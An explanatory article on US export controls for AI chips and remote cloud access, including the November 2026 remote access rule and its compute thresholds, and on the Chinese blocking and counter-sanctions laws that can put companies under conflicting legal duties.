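# AI chip and cloud computing rules when companies face contradictory laws in rival countries

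## Background on AI chips, cloud computing and conflicting laws

AI chips are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Companies can buy them or rent time on them from a cloud provider, a firm that runs data centres and sells computing power over the internet. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it increasingly expects chip sellers and data centre operators to establish who their customers are, report on them and turn some of them away. China has passed laws that let it forbid companies to obey foreign restrictions and punish them if they do. A company with business in both countries may find that one government requires something the other prohibits. Governments and companies have not yet settled which of these duties companies can still carry out when the laws conflict, and under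 what conditions.

### Why governments regulate chips and rented computing

Policy researchers use the term "compute governance" for controls on AI chips and computing capacity that let a government learn about, or limit, what people do with AI. Chips are a practical target for such controls because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone who has them can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is suited to governance. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can exclude a user by withholding the hardware. Officials can measure computing power and verify the figure. Finally, very few companies make the chips.

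*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and lithography machines needed to make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates advanced packaging for the best AI chips, with no alternative at comparable scale. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025.

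The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting commercial and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that officials can add up across a whole data centre.

However, Epoch AI's 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. One estimate it cites, with wide uncertainty, is that over 100,000 Nvidia processors were smuggled in 2024 alone. Inspectors can also end up checking the wrong equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and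 serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already gone to China.

Epoch AI's figure also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A customer in Shanghai can use chips rented in Malaysia by sending code and data over the network and receiving the results, so the chips never enter China. A rule limited to shipments into China does not cover this. BIS (2026) gave this gap as its reason for the remote access rule of November 2026, which extends US chip controls to data centres in third countries that serve Chinese customers.

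Renting out computing power through the cloud still has an advantage for regulators. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its later use, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. The provider also knows how much computing each customer uses, because it bills them for it. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of US cloud services. They expected a ban to reduce US providers' market share while Chinese companies built their own capacity or found access elsewhere.

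### Duties to identify, report and refuse

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is a legal duty to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before and while serving it. Banks have had such duties for decades to guard against money laundering. A reporting duty goes further by requiring the company to pass what it knows to a government. A duty to refuse means the company may not sell or rent to certain customers, or must stop doing so.

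Egan and Heim worked out in detail an idea that Microsoft had already suggested, in which cloud providers would check customers whose computing use passed a threshold, keep records, report high-risk customers to the US government and deny access to those the government named. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) added checks on what kind of work customers run, and treated reporting to the authorities as separate from a provider's own record keeping and enforcement. They also warned that the scheme depended on adoption by many countries, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules.

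Separating the duties to identify customers, report on them and refuse them service matters because these duties provoke foreign governments to different degrees. A seller can do much of the identification itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe software that searches corporate filings and other public records for hidden owners. This work need not involve telling a government anything or cutting off a customer. Reporting moves information out of the company and often out of the country. Refusing service directly harms the customer, which gives the customer's government an obvious reason to object.

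In practice, a seller's duty to identify its customers can become a duty to refuse some of them. BIS guidance of May 2025, summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), lists "red flags" that a seller should investigate before shipping. One is a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If the law of the customer's country forbids it to disclose this, the seller may have to turn it away.

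### How a state claims to bind companies abroad

An extraterritorial measure is a law or order that one state applies to conduct or companies outside its territory. States justify such measures by citing some link between themselves and the conduct or company. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), issued by the US Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, explains to foreign companies which links the United States relies on.

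Nationality is the oldest and least disputed basis for jurisdiction. US sanctions bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the law of its host country, but some US programmes, including those on Cuba and Iran, apply to it because Americans own or control it. The host country may see this as a foreign government giving orders to a local company.

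Export controls depend mainly on where goods and technology come from, a principle the three departments summarise as "the law follows the goods". If a distributor in the United Arab Emirates buys a controlled American product and resells it to Iran without a licence, the distributor may be liable under US law, whatever its nationality. US controls also cover many products that never enter the United States. A foreign-made item normally falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, an item can also fall under the EAR because its maker used certain American technology, software or production equipment. Because chip factories around the world use American equipment, the United States can claim authority over an AI chip that a Taiwanese factory has made for a data centre in Singapore, and over what the data centre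 later does with it.

The last link is access to the state's market or currency. Dollar payments commonly pass through American banks, and a foreign company that routes a forbidden payment that way causes the bank to break US law and becomes liable itself. The Treasury can also sanction a foreign company for materially assisting someone already under sanctions, without showing that the company was bound by US law at the time. For a bank or a multinational, the threat of losing access to the US market and the dollar may matter more than any fine.

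Other governments, including friendly ones, contest these claims. *Extraterritorial sanctions on trade and investments and European responses* (2020), a study for the European Parliament, called US measures against Iran, Cuba and Russia a critical challenge for the European Union. China's foreign ministry described the remote access rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Yet China also makes such claims based on the origin of goods. When it put ten US companies on its export control list in June 2026, it forbade people and institutions of any country to supply them with dual-use items of Chinese origin, as Tao and Qi (2026) reported in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*. The dispute is therefore more about how closely goods must be linked to a country for its law to apply to them abroad than about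 whether it can ever apply.

### Laws against obeying foreign laws

A blocking statute forbids people under a state's jurisdiction from complying with specified foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996, at first to counter US measures that tightened the embargo on Cuba, including the Helms-Burton Act (*Building Resilience Against Secondary Sanctions in an Increasingly Polarized World*, 2021). Under China's version, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues a prohibition order against a named foreign measure. MOFCOM issued its first such order on 2 May 2026, declaring that US sanctions on five Chinese companies "shall not be recognized, enforced, or complied with" (translation by the law firm Fangda Partners). The order binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies as well as Chinese companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial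 Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

A counter-sanctions law lets a state punish those who carry out foreign sanctions against it, or lets its companies sue them. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* lists the penalties available under the Chinese regulations of April 2026. They include freezing assets in China and restricting trade or investment with the country, and Chinese companies that suffer losses may claim compensation in Chinese courts. The regulations combine these counter-sanctions powers with blocking powers. A blocking order warns companies by naming the foreign measure beforehand, but punishment may come without such an order. Debevoise notes that China had penalised foreign companies over their compliance with foreign measures before it issued any prohibition order.

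### Two kinds of contradiction

A company can face contradictory laws when one country forbids it to serve a customer and another forbids it to refuse that customer because of the first law. Suppose the United States forbids a cloud provider to rent chips to a company with a Chinese parent, and China prohibits compliance with the US rule. If the provider's subsidiary in China holds the contract, it breaks US law by keeping the customer and Chinese law by dropping the customer because of the US rule.

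That example is hypothetical for AI chips. MOFCOM responded publicly to the remote access rule on 17 November 2026 by threatening countermeasures if the United States persisted (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, Global Times, 2026), but a threat does not make compliance unlawful. If China issued an order, existing contracts would be the hardest cases, since White & Case warns that a foreign company might no longer be able to cite the foreign measure as grounds for ending a relationship. A company that had never taken the customer on could more easily give commercial reasons for turning it away.

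A conflict over disclosure arises when one law requires a company to give information to a government and another forbids it. Suppose a US licence requires a chip seller to tell BIS who owns a customer and what the customer uses the chips for, while the law of the customer's country bars the transfer of those records to foreign authorities. The seller can then keep its licence or obey the local law, but not both. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* describes a similar restriction, an April 2026 Chinese regulation that limits information gathering on Chinese supply chains. Because the regulation covers gathering information as well as handing it over, it could also make it harder to meet a rule that only requires a company to identify its customers.

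Many of the measures governments take against each other in trade disputes do not put companies under contradictory laws. On the day in June 2026 when China listed the ten US companies, it also barred 46 US firms from government procurement. Tao and Qi quote a Chinese expert who presented both steps as a reply to American blacklisting of Chinese companies. The listed firms lose suppliers or customers, but no company has to break one country's law to obey the other's. A Chinese exporter can stop shipping to a listed firm without violating US law. Such retaliation makes a restriction more damaging to the country that imposed it, but companies must still comply with the restriction.

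### Which contradictions are real

Two laws truly contradict each other only when no conduct satisfies both, and many apparent contradictions don't meet this test. If US law forbids a sale and Chinese law merely permits it, the company can obey both by not selling. Even where both laws are mandatory, permission from one of the governments may remove the conflict. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs advises companies caught by the May 2026 order to consider asking MOFCOM for an exemption or the US Treasury's sanctions office for a licence. MOFCOM may grant an exemption to a company that shows exceptional hardship or inconvenience, Fortune (2026) reported. Until one of the governments agrees, the company has no lawful course unless it can suspend the business for some other reason.

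Contract wording can resolve a smaller set of conflicts. Morgan Lewis notes that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in writing that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that each side promise only to share accurate information that the other needs for its own compliance, without endorsing either country's law. Such a clause would help a seller carry out its compliance checks, but it would not help if those checks showed that the seller had to refuse the sale.

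The remaining method is to split the business, so that one company or site serves Chinese customers and another serves everyone else. How well this works depends on the link the state uses to claim jurisdiction. A split can work against a claim based on nationality if the new company is truly independent, but it fails against a claim based on control as long as the old parent keeps control. It does little against a claim based on the origin of the chips, because they contain American technology whoever owns the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. This could limit how much of their business the rule affects, but it would not put the Chinese-facing part beyond US law. A split may also fail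 to protect a group in China, where countermeasures against one company can extend to the affiliates it owns or controls.

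## What the United States requires of chip sellers and data centres

For years BIS did not apply its export rules to renting out chips over a network, because the customer never received the chip. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply, which concluded that selling computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that before November 2026, US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where the same chips could not have been shipped without a licence. Similarly, BIS allowed a company to host controlled software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided they could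 not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

American providers could rent out computing power, but not to people under Treasury sanctions. In May 2025 BIS also warned exporters that they could need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese-headquartered customers in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning only helped when the exporter knew of this purpose, which few customers would disclose.

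### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department first tried to learn more about cloud customers by using powers meant to counter cyber attacks rather than export law. Foreign hackers often rent American servers, so in January 2021 President Trump ordered the department to require US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train very large models. Commerce combined the two requirements in a proposed rule in January 2024.

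The proposal would have required every US provider of rented servers and storage, and every foreign reseller of American cloud services, to run a customer identification programme. They would have had to collect and check each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and establish who ultimately owned the customer. Providers would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The 2023 order provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a cluster above a set size. Commerce could have ordered providers to close or restrict accounts from particular people or countries, but providers would not have had to turn customers away on their own judgement.

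Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left the 2021 order from his own first term in place, so the department kept its authority to require customer identification. Under the proposal, the US government would have regularly received reports about named foreign customers, many of whose governments might have objected. The duties data centres now face come from export law, and they depend much more on licences than on routine reports.

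### Chip factories as the first check

Most AI chip companies design their chips and pay a foundry, a contract chip factory, to make them. A designer can hide that it works for a restricted Chinese buyer, and the foundry's staff may have little besides a design file to go on. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it described as a response to public requests for more guidance on due diligence. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip from an advanced production process (roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation or later) is a restricted data centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise.

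A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer by name or treats the designer as authorised, in some cases on condition that the foundry collects information about the designer and reports it to BIS. The presumption can also be overcome if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes higher limits of 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which apply to packaged chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

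A conflict of laws would affect these two routes differently. The first requires a foundry to obtain facts about its customer and possibly pass them to Washington, and the customer's government could forbid the customer to supply them. The second relies on the transistor count, which the foundry or packager can establish from its own product without asking the customer. If neither route works, the foundry must treat the chip as restricted and refuse to ship it wherever the EAR require a licence it does not have.

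In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways foundries can clear chips for designers in places where AI chips need a licence, as part of the same rule that covers remote access. Morrison Foerster notes that where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered matters as well as where the designer is located. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced chip production in third countries.

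### Licences for H200-class chips

Nvidia's H200 AI chip went on sale in 2024. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny licences to sell such chips to China. It then began to judge applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which include the H200. To qualify for a licence, sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, counted in TPP, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must also run KYC procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access.

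That last condition requires a Chinese buyer to find out who uses its own data centre and keep out users the US government does not want there. The buyer must satisfy an American exporter that it does so, and the exporter must satisfy BIS. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged the new licensing requirements difficult to audit and enforce. It also argued against the policy itself, because the sales would give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and so help it develop better frontier models.

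US law also restricts sales to Chinese companies outside China. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo. Lawyers call these D:5/Macau-headquartered companies. D:5 is the EAR label for the embargoed countries, which include China, and the EAR count Hong Kong as part of China. A seller must therefore trace a buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent as well as check the delivery address and the name on the order. Without a licence, it must refuse a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company just as it would refuse the parent. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on companies with Chinese parents.

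### The remote access rule

The Malaysian subsidiary could still rent the chips it could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the EAR. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The text of the new rule uses the term "super intelligence" chips instead of "AI" chips because an executive order changed the official vocabulary.

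The rule's licence requirement applies to the chips. Anyone who exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a large amount of computing power. This includes indirect access, so selling through a reseller does not avoid the requirement. The rule is narrower than some accounts suggest, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, which describes it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concluded that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it. Renting out small amounts of computing power remains outside the new control.

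Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning others. A chip seller therefore gets little protection from choosing not to ask about a data centre's customers. BIS expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

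The licence test depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the seller has to investigate more than that. For example, a Singaporean company with a Chinese investor holding 30% and no parent in China appears to fall outside the licence requirement. The seller still has to look into the stake, since a minority holding may give the investor control. To do so, the seller needs the customer's shareholder records, and the customer has to be free to provide them.

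The rule also applies after the sale. A data centre in Malaysia might buy chips for local banks and two years later rent them to a Chinese AI company. The chips have not moved, but the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user. Under the new section, the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence before providing access above the threshold. Morrison Foerster says this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original purchase.

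Companies also cannot avoid this control by building the chips into foreign-made equipment, because BIS excluded the control from the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American content. If a Taiwanese server maker puts covered American chips into its own servers and someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use, the allowance does not apply, however small the value of the American content.

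The chip seller must learn who will run the data centre and whom it will serve. The operator must learn who its customers are and who owns them, and must keep checking as its business changes. If the planned service would exceed the threshold, the seller must get a licence or refuse the sale. If a later change in use would exceed it, the operator must get a licence or refuse the customer. BIS gets its information mainly from licence applications, which it reviews case by case and may approve.

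### How many chips reach the threshold

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

758 H200s come to 11,994,592 TPP, just under the limit, and one more takes the total to 12,010,416. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the 95th server crosses the limit. Ninety-five servers draw about one megawatt, a small part of what a modern commercial data centre uses.

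Operators reach the limit with far fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 processors, each able to perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 40,000 TPP, which gives the rack 2,880,000 TPP. Four racks total 11,520,000 TPP, slightly below the limit, and the 13th chip in the fifth rack takes the operator over it. Unless BIS raises the limit, operators will reach it with fewer machines in each new generation.

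The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. A customer running just under it nonstop at full speed for a year would complete about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the 10^26 that the 2023 executive order used to identify very large models. Real projects run well below full speed. The limit is therefore enough for serious commercial work and for training mid-sized models, but not for a frontier training run.

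An operator cannot stay below the limit just by spreading one customer over several buildings, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition fits training, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication, better than it fits inference, the running of a finished model. A Chinese company could serve its users from ten unlinked data centres, each with 700 H200s and run by a different operator. The operators would have no obvious way to learn of each other's contracts.

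It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers in one data centre. BIS refers to compute supplied to "companies" in the rule's summary, but to access for "an entity" in its explanation. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H200s, their combined use is over the limit, but no single firm is near it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key points on which industry should consider commenting. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will count all its Chinese customers together, which requires it to identify the parent companies of even its small customers.

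### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. A separate clause, with its own conditions, gives shipments already on their way on 19 November until 21 December 2026 to arrive.

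The wording of the 90-day provision shows that American leverage comes from control over future chip supplies. An operator in Johor with no American owners or staff may not care much about a notice from Washington, but it will want new chips, which BIS can withhold without taking the operator to court.

It is disputed whether these services were lawful before the rule. Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave remote access to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Operators can argue that they relied on published opinions from 2009 and 2014, and that BIS would hardly have needed a new rule, or a 90-day compliance period, if the law already prohibited the business.

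That argument is good for ordinary renting but much weaker where the renting was a cover for something else. An operator may have acted as a front while the Chinese customer chose, paid for and controlled the hardware, so that the real buyer was a company that needed a licence all along. Or the chips may have left the data centre altogether. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps onwards. The old opinions on cloud computing would be no defence to using a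 front, diverting chips or making false declarations.

### Exceptions and the five countries

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because China's large shopping and video platforms serve customers around the world and need computing power near them.

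To rely on the recommender exemption, an operator has to know what a customer runs as well as who owns it. The operator can establish ownership from documents and update it from time to time, but a customer can use the same chips to rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. Heim and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that cloud providers check the type of work their customers run. The exemption gives providers a strong reason to do so, at least for their Chinese customers, who may object to the checks.

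The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored older licence requirements, which had become uncertain, for a longer list of countries.

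The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, if the exporter or other supplier files reports with BIS. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company is still subject to the end-use control, like any other company, and needs a licence if its Malaysian site provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered customers.

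The five-country requirement is easier for a foreign operator to obey than the end-use control, because it applies to the supplier and no law in Malaysia or Brazil obliges an American company to sell chips there. But BIS threatened governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible responses included import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

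### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. One of its exceptions would have let many foreign buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H200s. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months.

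According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell whether the parts of the Diffusion Rule that had codified or reinforced older guidance still applied. Most of the Diffusion Rule is now gone, including its controls on model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Without that scope, the remote access rule would not cover a Taiwanese-made chip in a Brazilian data centre.

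Under the Diffusion Rule, KYC checks for most sales would have focused on the buyer's country and how much it had already bought. Under the new rule, a seller must ask whom the buyer will serve, and the buyer must keep asking the same about its own customers for as long as it has the chips.

### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS called the new control a logical extension of existing ones, reasoning that a company that may not buy these chips without a licence should not be able to rent them in bulk. The agency is concerned about computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models useful to armed forces and intelligence services. It gave weapons development, coordinated cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation as examples.

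The rule also followed political pressure. In the week before it appeared, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press. The BIS press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Companies may therefore find that licensing becomes stricter or looser as relations between Washington and Beijing change, regardless of the rule's text.

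Critics of controls on remote access doubt that the security gain outweighs the drawbacks. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which discussed earlier bills in Congress, accepted that such controls would probably restrict adversaries' ability to develop military equipment and AI, but argued that they would also limit innovation in the United States and urged lawmakers to weigh the two. Egan and Heim's objection to a blanket ban, that Chinese customers would build their own capacity or go elsewhere, is also somewhat relevant. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may move training back to China and run finished models abroad.

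The new rule partly addresses these objections, since it does not restrict small-scale renting and allows licences for renting above the limit. It does not address the objection about visibility, because a foreign data centre can no longer identify or cut off a Chinese company that trains its models at home on domestic or smuggled chips.

Industry lawyers have focused on whether the rules are workable. Besides the questions about the threshold and the status of past deployments, operators have to decide how to prove that no customer has a parent company in a D:5 country, including in places where company registers may be incomplete. Banks face the same problem under money laundering rules, but they have had decades of guidance and commercial databases to help them, while a cloud operator with a Chinese customer has until February to solve it.

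### Measures still pending

Congress may yet give the rule a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend US export control authority to remote access, so BIS would not need to tie its requirements to the movement or use of a chip. The Institute for Security and Technology expected that implementing it would require more KYC-style checks. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the backers of the Senate version. If the Senate does not act before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

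The November rule makes the bill less urgent but not redundant, because a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule. A statute would be harder to undo, and it would also weaken the argument that BIS has stretched a law about exports to cover a service.

The other unfinished measure concerns ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that sellers may not supply without a licence. For many years, the restriction did not cover a listed company's subsidiary unless the subsidiary was also on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own 50% or more. In November 2025 it suspended the rule for one year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User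 Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

If BIS lets the suspension lapse, checking a customer's name against the list will no longer be enough. A seller that knows a customer has a listed shareholder will have to find out the size of the stake and add it to the stakes of any other listed shareholders. If it cannot find out, it will have to get a licence or refuse the sale. This would apply to all goods under the EAR, not only AI chips, and sellers would need shareholder information that Chinese customers may be least able to give.

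## China's laws against obeying foreign restrictions

A company that turns away a Chinese customer to comply with US law may face a penalty or a lawsuit in China. China wrote most of the relevant law in 2020–21 and spring 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) concludes that the 2026 rules contain no entirely new concepts and mostly organise, strengthen and selectively extend the earlier ones. Four instruments now overlap, and an important difference between them is whether the Chinese government has to act before a company can break them.

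| Instrument | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Official step needed first | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Rules (January 2021) | Obeying a foreign measure that a prohibition order names | Chinese citizens and organisations, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries; others may face lawsuits | Prohibition order from MOFCOM | Warning, correction order, fine, damages |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, or helping to | Any organisation or individual | None for a lawsuit; a ministry's decision for countermeasures | Damages, blacklisting, asset freezes, entry bans |
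| Decree 834 (2026) | Cutting off or discriminating against Chinese partners in a way that harms China's supply chains; unlawful collection of supply chain information in China | Foreign organisations and individuals; for information, anyone | MOFCOM investigation for cutting off partners | Bans on trade, investment and dealings with Chinese companies |
| Decree 835 (2026) | Carrying out a foreign measure that claims improper jurisdiction, or helping to | Any organisation or individual | Finding by the Justice Ministry, then an order to the company before penalties | Damages, fines, limits on trade, data transfers and travel |

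### The instruments of 2021

MOFCOM adopted the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, known as the Blocking Rules, on 9 January 2021. Under the official English text, they apply when a foreign measure violates international law or the basic principles of international relations and unjustifiably stops Chinese citizens or companies from doing normal business with a third country or its companies. This describes secondary sanctions, which the United States uses to penalise foreigners for dealing with a country it has sanctioned. If Washington punishes a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil, Iran is the third country. A US ban on selling chips directly from California to Shanghai involves only two countries, so it falls outside the rules.

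The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China's legislature adopted on 10 June 2021, applies whether or not a third country is involved. The official text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (2021), concerns foreign states that contain or suppress China, take "discriminatory restrictive measures" against its citizens and organisations, and interfere in its internal affairs. Ministries may put anyone who takes part in drawing up, deciding on or carrying out such measures on a countermeasures list, and may also act against a listed person's spouse and close relatives or a listed organisation's senior managers. It is not obvious whether a measure has to meet all three descriptions. A chip control aimed at Chinese-headquartered companies does treat them differently from others, but the claim that it interferes in China's internal affairs is much easier to dispute.

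Article 12 of the law matters most to companies. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* summarises it as barring any organisation or individual from implementing discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, or helping to implement them. Those harmed may sue to stop the conduct and recover their losses. Claimants need not wait for a ministry to condemn the foreign measure. Morrison Foerster reports that courts in Beijing and Shanghai agreed to hear two suits that a Chinese energy company brought in February and March 2026, although MOFCOM had never issued a prohibition order at the time.

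In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules for implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (*实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*). The rules extend countermeasures to foreign organisations and individuals that carry out, assist or support acts endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. They specify that officials can freeze assets including bank deposits, shares, intellectual property and money owed by customers. According to Mondaq, they also give government departments a role in acting against those who implement foreign measures, which Article 12 of the law had left to the injured party.

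### The two decrees of 2026

Law firms date the new decrees differently because Premier Li Qiang signed each one days before the government published it. Li signed Decree 834, on supply chain security, on 31 March 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2026), and the government published it on 7 April. He signed Decree 835, on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction, on 7 April, and the government published it on 13 April. Each took effect on promulgation. Morgan Lewis takes that to mean the publication date, and White & Case the signing date.

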